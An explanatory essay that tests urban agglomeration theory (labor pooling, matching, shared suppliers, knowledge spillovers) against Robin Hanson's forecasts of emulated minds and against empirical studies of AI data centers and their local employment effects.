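# Does the economic theory of cities apply to digital minds and AI data centers?

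## Why cities form, and why Hanson expects ems to live in a few of them

Agglomeration economies are the gains in productivity that people and firms get from being near one another. Economists use them to explain why cities exist despite being crowded and expensive. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has applied the theory to "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains that could work and be copied. Ems don't exist yet, but Hanson predicts that they would crowd into a handful of huge, dense cities. People now use similar reasoning to discuss where AI data centers will cluster. Whether the reasoning holds depends on what makes cities productive and how much of that would still apply if the workers were software.

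### What people gain from having neighbors

Duranton and Puga (2003) note in *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* that buildings and paving covered only 1.9% of the United States in 1992, yet almost all recent development was within a kilometer of older development. A theorem that the economist David Starrett published in 1978 shows why this clustering needs an explanation. If land is the same everywhere, moving goods is costly, and nothing gets cheaper to make at a larger scale, then in any competitive equilibrium each household produces everything it needs on the spot and nobody trades. Cities that trade with each other therefore require increasing returns of some kind.

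In 1890, Alfred Marshall gave the classic account of where those returns come from, which economists still teach as three sources. Labor pooling is the gain from a shared local labor market, where workers can move from a firm with too little work to one with too much without leaving town. Input sharing is the gain from using the same suppliers and facilities, which one firm could not support alone. Knowledge spillovers are what people and firms learn from others nearby without paying for it, as when Marshall wrote that the secrets of a trade in an industrial district are "as it were in the air".

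Marshall was thinking mostly of firms in one trade. Jane Jacobs, who wrote about cities in the 1960s, argued that the important ideas cross from one trade into another, so a city gains most from having many different industries. Economists call these gains Jacobs externalities. *The Global Value of Cities*, which uses the job histories of 513 million workers in 191 countries, gives some support for this. It finds that the cities that add most to a worker's pay are larger and have a wider mix of industries. But large cities tend to have both bigger industries and more of them, which makes it hard to separate effects within industries from effects across them. Duranton and Puga (2020), in *The Economics of Urban Density*, describe this as largely an open question.

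In their 2003 chapter, Duranton and Puga also argue that Marshall's list is a poor basis for theory. Take a model in which a bigger market helps firms find inputs that suit them. If the inputs are workers, the model looks like Marshall's labor market. If they are parts, it looks like input sharing, and if they are ideas, like a knowledge spillover, though the mechanism is the same each time. So they regroup the theory by mechanism:

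- **Sharing** covers facilities too costly for one user, such as an ice rink, which a thousand people can share but which nobody can build at a thousandth of the size. It also covers a wide range of suppliers, narrower specialization, and the pooling of risks.
- **Matching** is the better fit between workers and jobs, or between buyers and suppliers, that a larger market allows.
- **Learning** covers the creation, spread and accumulation of knowledge.

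One of their sharing models shows how small economies of scale add up to a large one. Each supplier of a specialized input pays a fixed cost before it makes anything, so a small city can support only a few suppliers. In equilibrium every supplier is the same size, and their number grows in proportion to the workforce, L. Firms that make final goods have no economies of scale of their own, since doubling all their inputs only doubles their output. They do become more productive when they have more kinds of input to draw on. The output of the whole sector, in suitable units, comes to

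Y = L^(1+ε)

where ε is larger the harder it is to substitute one input for another. Output per worker is then L^ε, which rises with the size of the city.

### Clusters that have other causes

A map of factories or data centers does not show why they are there. A company may put ten thousand workers on one site because large plants are cheaper to run than small ones. That is an economy of scale inside one firm, and it would exist even with no other firms nearby. A big enough plant creates a factory town, which Duranton and Puga call the exception in most countries.

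A site may also have a locational advantage, such as a harbor, a mine or cheap power, that makes it attractive regardless of who else is there. Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, cites an estimate that natural advantages, even very widely defined, predict only about 20% of the clustering of industries. Chance accounts for some of the rest, since even randomly placed firms would form some clusters. Puga also reports that about half of narrowly defined industries in the United Kingdom cluster more than chance would produce, mostly at distances under 50 kilometers. People have also gathered for noneconomic reasons, such as religion and defense against enemies (Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, 2024, *The benefits and costs of agglomeration*).

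These distinctions matter for computing because economies of scale and cheap power alone could explain why one company has a giant data center campus beside a dam, without any agglomeration economies.

Hanson predicts both concentration and density, but an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other. Concentration is the share of activity found in a few places, and density is activity per unit of area or volume. The United States has about ten times as many people per square kilometer as Canada, but Duranton and Puga calculate that the average Canadian has about 343,000 people living within ten kilometers, against 306,000 for the average American, because Canada's people are concentrated in a small part of its land. Similarly, all the world's ems could be in three places, with their hardware either stacked tightly or spread over whole provinces.

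### Hanson's argument

To make an em, or brain emulation, engineers would scan a human brain and build a computer model that processes signals the way that brain does. The em would start with the person's habits and skills. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) assumes that ems are cheap to make, that they can run at different speeds (a kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed), and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. In this scenario, most ems work in virtual offices, and copying drives almost all wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Because factories can produce workers as fast as machines, the economy might double every few weeks.

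Hanson's case for em cities starts from the idea that a city's size reflects a balance between gains and losses. This idea is standard in economics, and there is good evidence for it. Card, Rothstein and Yi (*Location, Location, Location*, 2023) find that local housing costs in the United States at least cancel the extra pay in high-wage areas, so a worker who moves to a larger area has no more left to spend after paying for housing.

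Hanson gives figures for the benefits and costs of larger cities. When a city's population doubles, productivity per person rises by about 10% and patents per person by 21%, and each person needs 11% less road and 9% less electrical cable. But crime per person also rises by 12%, AIDS cases per person by 17%, and congestion costs per person by 34%.

The balance between the benefits and drawbacks of city size has shifted before. In the farming era, most people lived in the smallest settlements, and towns of any given size held in total only about 75% as many people as towns half that size. Crime, disease and transport problems outweighed the benefits of larger towns. In rich countries today, people are spread about evenly across city sizes, from a few thousand people up to the largest city the nation can fill. Hanson credits industry with reducing the drawbacks of size and increasing the gains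 from specialization and innovation.

The costs of city life would fall again for ems. Well-designed computers can be very secure against theft and disease. More importantly, ems can meet in virtual reality without moving the hardware that runs them. Hanson argues that congestion now limits the size of cities, so eliminating most travel could lead to much larger ones. He expects most ems to live in a few giant cities, possibly just one, and the distinction between a city and a nation to disappear.

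The weak premise is that congestion is what limits city size. Crowding people together has costs other than travel, and some have nothing to do with meetings. Duranton and Puga report that building costs per unit of floorspace rise with height, slowly for low buildings and more than proportionally for skyscrapers. The typical high-rise tenant also spends 23 minutes a day waiting for or riding elevators. Ems would save that time, but floorspace in tall buildings would still cost more to build.

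Politics also limits how large cities grow. In the model in *Urban Growth and its Aggregate Implications* (Duranton and Puga, 2020), existing residents of productive cities use planning rules to keep newcomers out, and relaxing those rules in the three most productive American cities might bring gains of about 8% for the whole economy. Hanson proposes that em cities could allocate space by auction instead of zoning, but a city would have to adopt this over the objections of whoever benefits from the old rules.

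### The trillion-em community

Hanson also has an argument for very large em cities that doesn't rely on a theory of cities. In the blog post *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, Hanson observes that foragers lived in bands of about 30, farmers in communities of about 1,000, and people in industrial societies in metropolitan areas of about a million. Each number is roughly the square of the one before. Squaring again gives em cities of a trillion, with a range from ten billion to a hundred trillion.

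Three points are very little evidence for an extrapolation. Each is the middle of a wide range (farming communities ran from about 300 to 3,000), and Hanson says good data are hard to find. Other smooth curves pass through the same three points. A quadratic on a logarithmic scale, for example, gives about 30 billion for the next era, less than a thirtieth of what squaring gives. Hanson also accepts that the pattern has to break down, since the next squaring would mean a community of a trillion trillion, far more than the growth trend would allow. The post mentions an earlier estimate of roughly a trillion, based on ems taking up little space and being able to visit each other without travel. That estimate depends on the congestion argument, so it adds little independent support.

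### How much a bigger city raises productivity

Hanson's figure of 10% higher productivity per doubling of population is high by current standards. As early as 2009, Puga put the range of careful estimates at 3 to 8%. Economists usually state the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in productivity that goes with a 1% change in population, and Hanson's figure is equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.14.

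Much of the difference comes from who moves to cities. If able people prefer big cities, wages there will be high even if moving there raises no one's pay. To account for this, Card and colleagues followed about 110 million American workers as they changed jobs and places from 2010 to 2018, and separated the part of pay that stays with the worker from the part that depends on the employer. The raw elasticity of earnings with respect to the size of the local labor market was 0.075. After removing the effect of worker sorting, it was 0.034, which means that earnings rise about 2.4% when the size of the market doubles. *Unraveling urban advantages* (Donovan, Graaff and colleagues, 2024) pooled 6,684 estimates from 294 studies and concluded that the elasticity is probably between 0.015 and 0.039. It also found that selective publication had inflated the estimates in the literature.

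The low figures may leave out the part of the gain that takes years to arrive. In *Urban Growth*, Duranton and Puga estimate an elasticity of about 0.05 in the short term and about 0.08 once they include what workers learn over time. Research on Spain found that about half the benefit of working in a dense city builds up with experience, and that workers keep this part when they leave. Card and colleagues found the same effect in the United States, but it was modest and hardly changed their estimates of what each place pays. The right number is unsettled, though all of these estimates are well below 0.14.

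### Would cheap communication disperse ems instead?

Hanson's readers raised the main objection in comments on a blog post about city sizes. They argued that cheap communication should encourage people to spread out, so ems that can meet over a network may not need cities at all. The commenter who put this most clearly allowed one exception, that ems might run so fast that signal delays from the speed of light would become a nuisance and pull them together again.

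Hanson replied that communication is a form of transport, so ems still have a reason to cluster as long as communication costs less between those who are close together, counting the cost of delay. Hanson added that ems would still gain from physical interaction, and that tightly clustered data centers are cities.

Hanson's own forecast for humans strengthens the objection. *Remote Work Specializes*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that good enough remote work would let whole continents "function like single huge cities", because every worker could compete for every job without moving. People would no longer have to live in a large city to get the benefits of a large market. A companion post, *Our Brave New Merged World*, predicts that beach towns will boom and "the largest cities will lose". Hanson therefore expects the ability to meet without traveling to shrink the largest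 human cities, yet also expects it to create giant cities of ems.

The two forecasts can be reconciled. A human who works remotely can choose a home for its climate, its views or the family nearby, while an em can have a virtual beach anywhere. Delay also matters far more to fast minds, and Hanson estimates that kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably. But this explanation changes the argument, because ems would no longer gather because meetings are easy, but to avoid delay and for whatever else physical closeness still provides.

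### A simple model of the disagreement

A small model, offered only as an illustration, makes the disagreement more exact. Let N be the number of workers in a city. Each worker produces A·N^b and bears crowding costs of c·N^g, so the net benefit per worker is

A·N^b − c·N^g

If g is larger than b, costs eventually outrun gains. The best size is where one more worker adds as much to the gains as to the costs, that is, where bA·N^(b−1) = gc·N^(g−1). Solving for N gives

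N* = (bA/gc)^(1/(g−b))

Hanson's 10% and 34% per doubling give b ≈ 0.14 and g ≈ 0.42, if we use congestion to represent all the drawbacks of crowding. We measure N in units of the starting optimum, so the best city begins at size 1.

Hanson claims that virtual meetings lower c. The objection is that they also lower b, because a worker who can reach everyone over a network gains less from having many of them in the same city. The table gives the best city size after each change, using Hanson's figures and two newer sets. In the table, halving b leaves output at the starting size unchanged but makes it rise more slowly as the city grows.

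| Best city size after the change (start = 1) | Hanson's figures (b = 0.14, g = 0.42) | Gain from Card and colleagues (b = 0.034, g = 0.42) | Long-run figures from Duranton and Puga (b = 0.08, g = 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve c | about 11 | about 6 | about 10 billion |
| Halve b | about 0.14 | about 0.18 | about 1/20,000 |
| Halve both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column uses the estimates in *Urban Growth*, where Duranton and Puga put the elasticity of urban costs at about 0.07, with congestion adding about 0.04. The ten billion figure is too unreliable to serve as a forecast, because it comes from dividing by g − b, a small difference between two uncertain numbers, and applies the formula far beyond the size of any city that has ever existed. We therefore can't use this kind of reasoning to predict how big em cities would be.

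The bottom row is the same in every column because b and c enter the bracket as a ratio, and halving both doesn't change it. With A and g fixed, the best city grows only if b/c rises.

Hanson's reply to the commenters shows that b, the gains from closeness, stays above zero, which is enough for some clustering. For giant cities, b must also shrink by a smaller proportion than c, the costs of closeness. If virtual meetings cut c to a tenth of its present level and networks cut b to a twentieth, the best city would be about a fifth of its present size on Hanson's figures.

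## Labor pooling, matching and shared suppliers when workers can be copied

Copying software workers can replace most of what a city contributes to labor pooling and matching, as long as hardware is easy to get. It replaces less of the city's contribution to input sharing, because a data center's suppliers provide heavy equipment and human labor.

### What a firm gains from a large labor market

Marshall wrote that an industry gathered in one place offers "a constant market for skill". Paul Krugman turned the remark into a model in 1991, and Duranton and Puga work through a corrected version. A firm with l workers has revenue

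(a + e)l − ½bl²

Here a is the average value of the first worker, e is a random shock to the firm's demand with mean zero and variance s², and b measures how quickly the value of an extra worker falls as the firm grows. This b is different from the elasticity b in the model of city size.

The firm sees its shock and then hires until the last worker adds exactly the wage, w. That means a + e − bl = w, so it hires l = (a + e − w)/b workers. Subtracting the wage bill from revenue leaves a profit of (a + e − w)²/2b. Because profit depends on a square, good and bad years don't cancel out. The firm expands in good years and shrinks in bad ones, so it gains more from a good shock than it loses from an equally bad one. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

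Expected profit = [(a − E(w))² + Var(e − w)]/2b

The size of the labor market matters through the last term. Suppose n firms share a fixed workforce of L. Averaging their hiring conditions gives a wage of

w = a − bL/n + (the average of the n shocks)

A firm's own shock makes up 1/n of that average. If the shocks are independent, Var(e − w) = s²(1 − 1/n).

Take a = 10, E(w) = 4, b = 1 and s = 2, and let the shock be +2 or −2 with equal chance. These numbers imply six workers per firm. An isolated firm employs the same six people every year because they have no other employer. It bids their wage up to 6 in a good year, and the wage drops to 2 in a bad year. Its profit is 18 in both. With ten firms in town, one firm's good year raises the wage by only a tenth as much, and expected profit is 19.8.

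If the isolated firm can instead run copies of a software worker at a fixed hardware rent of 4, it runs eight copies in a good year and four in a bad one, for profits of 32 and 8. The average is 20, which a human city approaches as it adds firms but never reaches. Copying therefore gives an isolated firm the whole benefit of a large labor market. It also helps when a boom hits every employer at once, which a large labor market can't do because the boom just raises everyone's wages.

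Even for humans, this model gives little reason for giant cities. Ten firms capture 90% of the possible gain, and a hundred capture 99%. A firm that moves to the larger of two cities also bids up wages there, which can make the move unprofitable. Duranton and Puga report a result by Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg which implies that, with the numbers above, two cities could coexist even if the smaller one had only about 5% of the firms and workers. Still, pooling seems to affect where human industries locate. Puga cites evidence that industries cluster more when employment at their plants rises and falls independently.

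### When hardware is scarce

The figure of 20 depends on a fixed hardware rent. Hanson was already predicting low wages for copied minds in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). In a later interview with Gizmodo, he divided the em wage into the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. He added the condition that factories can make a lot of em computers quickly.

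Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar point about AI workers, whose number can grow at least as fast as manufacturers build hardware for them. That may be fast enough to meet demand that grows over months, but manufacturers can't add machines in time for a surge that lasts an afternoon. During the surge, the number of machines is as fixed as the number of workers in a town, so a firm that owns six machines and can't trade capacity with anyone again earns an average profit of 18.

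The labor pool therefore becomes a pool of computing capacity. Suppose 100 users have independent demands, each with a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 5, and everyone plans for two standard deviations above the mean. Separately, each user needs 20 units, or 2,000 in total. If they share, their average total demand is 1,000 units, and the standard deviation of the total is only 5 × √100 = 50, because high demand from some users offsets low demand from others, so they need 1,100 units.

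| Arrangement | Units of hardware needed |
|---|---|
| 100 users with their own machines | 2,000 |
| Ten separate pools of ten users | 1,316 |
| One pool of 100 users | 1,100 |
| One pool of 100 users whose demands have a correlation of 0.2 | 1,456 |

Ten small pools achieve about three quarters of the possible saving. Demand within a region is correlated because people there tend to be busy at the same hours, so a pool may gain more from users in another time zone than from more users nearby.

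This calculation does not depend on where the machines are. A human labor pool extends only about as far as people will commute, but a computing job can run at any site with idle machines if its program and data can move there too. Ten distant sites that can exchange jobs freely need 1,100 units in total, the same as one giant site.

Some jobs can't move easily. A petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) takes about nine days to cross a link that carries ten gigabits per second, so it is often quicker to run the job where the data are. Latency, the time a signal takes to travel somewhere and back, keeps some jobs near the people or programs waiting for answers. An em in the middle of a conversation is also hard to move, although Hanson expects employers usually to copy whole teams together. Laws may also require certain data to stay in one country.

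Jobs like these give operators a reason to build larger sites. This is a real agglomeration economy, but the benefit shrinks quickly as sites grow. If every job in the example had to stay at its site, ten sites would need 20% more hardware than one, while two sites would need only 4% more.

### One good worker in every suitable job

Puga describes a matching model by Robert Helsley and William Strange in which skills are points on a circle. Firms are evenly spaced around the circle, workers are spread around all of it, and retraining costs more the further a worker is from the employer's point. With m firms on a circle of length 1, the average distance from a worker to the nearest firm is 1/(4m), so doubling the number of firms halves the average mismatch.

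There is some evidence for matching among humans. Puga cites a study of new economics PhDs, who were more likely to find a job in fields with more openings and more candidates. Another study found that couples in which both partners have college degrees increasingly live in the largest metropolitan areas, perhaps because both can find suitable work there. The quality of the matches is harder to measure, and Puga considered this the area where evidence was most needed.

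When workers can be copied, an employer doesn't have to settle for the closest fit among local candidates. It can run a copy of a suitable worker from anywhere, and the same individual can fill every similar job at once. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a "clan" and predicts that the 1,000 most productive clans will earn most wages. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* gives a smaller figure, with most ems copied from "the best few hundred humans". Both numbers are guesses, but the argument about location requires only that the best candidate can be sent over a network.

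Training costs also favor copying a few workers many times. If training costs as much as a year of hardware rent and a thousand copies split the cost, each copy's share is less than nine hours' rent. Hanson adds that employers would want trainees to turn out very differently, since they can copy the best one and ignore the rest. A firm could in effect produce its own large pool of candidates without being in a large city.

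A copied outsider lacks knowledge of a particular firm, such as its customers, its habits and the quirks of its old software. The firm can partly solve this by copying an em who has already learned these things, so it pays for the learning once, but the knowledge goes out of date. Hanson expects "spurs", copies that last no longer than a workday, to do most em work. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but what a spur learns on the job is lost when it ends. Firms would therefore still need some long-lived, experienced workers, though they could work from a distant data center.

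Copying also requires the owner's permission. Hanson expects most ems to guard against theft of their minds, because a thief could enslave or torture a stolen copy or extract its secrets. AI developers can keep a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, private and sell access only to instances, which are running copies of the model. An isolated firm still gets the full benefit of pooling if the owner charges a steady price and can always supply more instances. It loses that benefit if the owner charges more whenever the firm is busy, just as the isolated firm in the first example lost it by bidding up its own workers' wages. To protect their secrets, owners might run their models at a few trusted sites, but customers would not need to be nearby.

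Employers may not want the best match for every job. Hanson's post *Cooperate or Specialize* suggests that em societies will be wary of clans, because copies who favor their own clan could damage an organization even more than family favoritism does today.

### Suppliers that a network can't replace

Suppliers lead an industry to cluster only when they are themselves concentrated in certain places, however much the industry buys from them. Puga gives the example of meat processing, which buys heavily from farms and from makers of plastic film. Both are spread all over the country, so meat processors gain little by locating together.

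Code, data and software services can be supplied from anywhere. If an em firm's lawyers and accountants are also software, the firm doesn't need to be in a city center to be near them. But the data center that runs them needs substations, fiber, cooling equipment and technicians on site or nearby. Several data centers can share a substation or a crew of fiber installers that one alone could not fully use. Data centers also employ many people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) puts the number in the United States at 501,000 in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016.

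If suppliers gather around data centers, local employment should rise after one opens. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, tested this with opening dates for about 770 American facilities. The May 2026 version of the paper covers 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. These counties were already growing faster than others, so a simple comparison would credit data centers with growth that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, they compared each county with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of counties without large data centers whose employment had followed the same path before the opening. The estimated effect is the gap in employment between the county and its synthetic control after the opening.

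After six years, employment in the information sector, which includes telecommunications, data hosting and internet services, was 22% higher than in the control counties, or about 500 jobs in the median county. The result depended on the type of data center. Counties with only hyperscale sites, which companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own computing, had an average gain of 43%, or about 290 jobs, from the opening year through year six. Counties with only colocation sites, which rent space to many firms, had no gain. Hyperscale counties tend to be smaller, which inflates percentages, but a gap of 36 percentage points remained when Bahar and Wright compared counties of similar size. They found no clear effect in counties with a single large facility.

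Bahar and Wright first suggested that hyperscale sites attract suppliers such as fiber contractors and network management companies. Their follow-up, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), points to customers instead. Telecommunications jobs, which include fiber installers, rose by 46% in hyperscale counties and 36% in colocation counties, a difference too small to explain the contrast between the two types of county. Most of that contrast came from internet publishing and web search, whose firms use a lot of computing. Job advertisements from other data-hosting companies also nearly tripled within five kilometers of new hyperscale sites, although that estimate is based on 17 sites. Software publishers showed no such clustering.

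The statistical evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Bahar and Wright gave 300 counties without data centers a made-up opening date, and more than half showed a gap in information jobs at year six at least as large as the average for real openings. They also left out established hubs such as Northern Virginia, which has about a quarter of the facilities in their source data and should show any agglomeration economies most clearly.

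Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes revised results from later in 2026. They cover about 1,500 facilities and compare places that got a data center with places where developers announced one but then canceled it. Over the first decade, data-processing jobs rose 56% and telecommunications jobs rose 43%, though the telecommunications gain was limited to counties with hyperscale data centers. This makes the supplier explanation plausible again. Wages did not change, and a typical county gained only 100 to 200 jobs.

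It is also unclear whether a data center needs existing suppliers nearby to raise employment. In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, Yue and Zeng (2026) found that employment rose about 4.1% in metropolitan counties after a first data center opened and hardly at all elsewhere. They credit the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers already in the metropolitan counties. In the May version of their paper, Bahar and Wright found a larger effect on total employment in the smaller half of their counties (5.6%) than in the larger half (3.3%), but many counties in the smaller half were not small by national standards.

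All of these studies count human jobs, so they can show that some human suppliers and customers gather near data centers, but not whether software workers produce more when other software workers are nearby. A county's employment figures would be the same whether its data centers ran a million AI instances or none, as long as the staff stayed the same. To test for an effect on software, researchers would have to compare the output of the same model at isolated and clustered sites. Nearby suppliers could still help software workers indirectly by making data centers cheaper to build and repair, which would lower hardware rent.

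Physical suppliers might matter more to ems than to people. To a kilo-em, a one-hour delivery would seem to take about six weeks. Hanson expects slow transport to encourage very local production. That could draw suppliers and data centers together, or lead each site to keep its own spare parts and workshops, leaving less for neighbors to share.

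## Knowledge spillovers and variety among minds that share what they learn

Of Marshall's three gains, knowledge spillovers seem the easiest to get over a network, because software can send what it knows as data. This is largely true of AI models whose instances share weights, but much less so of ems. In both cases, copying spreads existing knowledge better than it produces new ideas.

### Why people learn from their neighbors

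Much human skill is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully explain it. Beginners learn it by watching someone, trying it and being corrected. People also often learn something useful by chance, in a conversation about something else, and they talk more freely about their failures with someone they know and trust. In Marshall's description of an industrial district, "if one man starts a new idea, it is taken up by others", who add suggestions of their own.

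Duranton and Puga present a model in which learning alone is enough to create cities. Workers live for two periods and start out unskilled. A young worker can learn only by meeting skilled workers face to face, and the chance of success, f(S), rises with the number of skilled workers in the city, S. Success is worth V to the pupil, who pays half of it to the teacher. If living in the city costs an extra k, a young worker moves there when

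f(S) × V/2 > k

With V = 100 and k = 20, the chance of success has to be above 40%. Skilled workers stay in the city when they are old because they can earn money by teaching.

The model assumes that learning has to happen face to face. If a worker anywhere could acquire the skill by transferring a file, the chance of success would no longer depend on S, and nobody would pay k to learn.

### Ems can copy a skill but can't combine two

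Ems would only partly escape this need for teachers. Hanson assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can make a few useful tweaks to an em but can't usefully reorganize it. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) assumes an employer can copy an em but can't extract its musical ability or merge two copies that have diverged. Hanson limits this assumption to an early era and leaves open what might be possible later.

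Suppose one em has spent a year learning tax law and another has spent a year learning accounting. An employer who wants both skills in one mind has to have one em spend another year learning the other subject. For a kilo-em that takes just under nine hours of ordinary time, and the employer can then copy the result as often as it likes. But Hanson expects ems to become less flexible with experience and to retire within a few subjective centuries, so one mind can't keep adding skills forever.

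Knowledge also disappears when copies such as spurs end. Hanson imagines a software developer who splits into several copies, one for each part of a large program. When the parts are finished, most of the copies end and one remains to test the whole program. The code survives, but anything the copies that ended had learned and not written down is lost.

Ems with different training would therefore still need to teach each other by talking and demonstrating, as people do. But Hanson expects em growth to depend more on adding hardware and workers and less on innovation, so these spillovers might matter less to their economy than to ours.

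### One training run can teach every instance

Instances of the same AI model have the same weights, so they don't need to teach each other what those weights contain. A developer can also collect records of work done at a hundred sites and train one model on all of them. This combines lessons from many instances in one set of weights, which can't be done with ems. But new training can damage old skills.

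Sending the new weights to other sites is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can send it in

(16 × 10^12) / (100 × 10^9) = 160 seconds

Distance adds very little to the transfer time, since a signal in optical fiber takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. Each site that receives the weights can pass them on. If the number of sites with the update doubles every 160 seconds, it grows from one to 1,024 in about 27 minutes.

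The weights contain only what training put there. An instance that spends a day on a company's accounts learns a lot about them, but this knowledge is only in its context, the text it is working with. When the job ends, the knowledge is lost unless the instance writes it down or passes it on, or the developer trains on the record. Notes are as easy to send as weights, but the instance has to guess what will be useful later when it writes them.

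Conversation between copies doesn't help much when they all start with the same information. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small open models, in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition it saw other agents' answers, and in a control condition it saw only its own previous answer. Reconsidering alone raised accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points, and debate came within 3 points of that. The agents seem to have gained from reconsidering the question and hardly at all from each other. But they had no private experience to share. Instances that had each spent a month with a different customer would have more to tell each other.

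Companies also share weights only among their own instances. A developer that updates its instances is training its own workforce, which doesn't count as a spillover. Rival developers keep their weights, data and methods secret, but engineers who change jobs or talk to friends can still carry some of this knowledge between companies. These engineers have the usual human reasons to live near each other.

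Knowledge could also spread through customers. If a developer trains on records from many client firms, a lesson from one client can reach that client's competitors in any country. That would be a true spillover that doesn't require proximity, but it also gives clients a reason to forbid training on their records.

### Will AI make human cities less useful?

People predicted that the railroad, the telegraph and the internet would make cities obsolete, but most urban economists now think that such technologies have generally made cities more concentrated. AI might have a different effect because it can provide knowledge without a knowledgeable person at the other end, which a telephone call requires. A beginner in a small town would then have less need of experienced colleagues nearby.

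A 2026 forecast based on this argument is that the elasticity of output per person with respect to city size will be at least 0.01 lower in 2035 than in 2025. The forecaster acknowledges that research may remain an exception, because it depends on combining ideas to make new ones. The forecast could also be wrong if AI has little lasting effect on the economy by 2035, if other forces offset its effect, or if it concentrates economic activity in cities.

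A drop of 0.01, from 0.05 to 0.04, would be hard to detect because it would only reduce the gain from doubling a city's population from about 3.5% to 2.8%. When Card and colleagues corrected for which workers live where, their estimate changed by four times as much as this drop, so the test needs the same method in both years. Even then, a drop wouldn't show that AI was the cause. The forecaster suggests that a better test is whether the extra pay in large cities, especially for young workers, is smaller in industries more exposed to AI.

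The main evidence that AI can replace an experienced colleague comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could edit or ignore. Access to it raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months of experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months and no assistant.

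Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant was spreading the habits of the best workers. Low-skilled workers began to write more like high-skilled ones in their chats, which fits this explanation. They seem to have learned something lasting, because during outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, they were still more productive than they had been before they got the assistant.

This looks like a knowledge spillover that doesn't depend on where the learner is. But it took place within one firm and its contractors, and the study didn't examine whether location came to matter less. The best workers also followed the suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they contribute fewer original answers, later models will have fewer good examples to learn from.

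The gains may not carry over to every workplace. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where AI improved how agents interacted with customers but not how well they resolved customers' problems. AI also disrupted the top performers' work.

### Remote teams and new ideas

The exception for research rests mainly on evidence about scientists and inventors. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams based in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They measured how far each work displaced what came before it:

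D = (n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ is the number that cite both, and n₃ is the number that cite only the references. A positive score means later researchers tended to treat the paper as a new starting point. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and a 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

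The share of papers with a positive score fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams more than 600 kilometers apart. For patents it fell from 67% to 55%. Most of this gap comes from differences between the teams. After Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size and other factors, and compared the same authors in both settings, the share was 19.5% for remote papers and 20.4% for same-city papers. For patents it was 56.5% and 58.2%. The remaining penalty is about 3 to 4% in relative terms, which is a weak reason to concentrate people in a large city.

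The division of labor changed more. According to journals' statements of who did what, the same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when working with people in their own city and 51% when working remotely, while their share of the experimental work hardly changed. Junior researchers were affected most, since remote coauthors were less likely to plan research together when one was much more cited than the other. Lin and colleagues conclude that distance does more harm early in a project, while ideas are still hard to put into words. This would explain why other studies find that remote work can raise productivity in call centers but hampers creative work.

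Some of these problems are specific to humans. Teams spread across time zones did worse than remote teams within one time zone, but AI instances can work at any hour. An operator can also include every instance in the planning, whatever its status. Instances with the same weights already share most of the background that human colleagues struggle to explain to each other.

Ems would have human personalities, so they would probably still trust people they know and care about status. But they could work in virtual offices where they overhear each other and meet by chance, as long as signal delays were short. The data on scientists can't show whether that would remove the penalty for working remotely, because "remote" there means living in different cities.

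Minds with different backgrounds, such as ems copied from different people or models from different developers, may still find it hard to explain half-formed ideas to each other. These pairs are also the most likely to have something new to exchange.

### How much variety is there among copies?

In the fifteenth century, Flemish painters knew how to paint fine detail in oil, and Italian painters knew linear perspective. *Urban Networks* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Zou, 2015) recounts how each technique spread to the other region. A thousand copies of one Flemish painter would have had much less to teach each other. Jacobs externalities depend on this kind of difference, although too much can also be a problem. Duranton and Puga describe a model in which people work best with partners who are different enough to learn from but similar enough to understand.

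Ems copied from different people would know different things. Hanson expects their work teams to mix sources of information and styles of thinking, and rarely to include two copies of the same person.

Language models may offer less variety than you would expect from the number of companies making them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and scored their similarity, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

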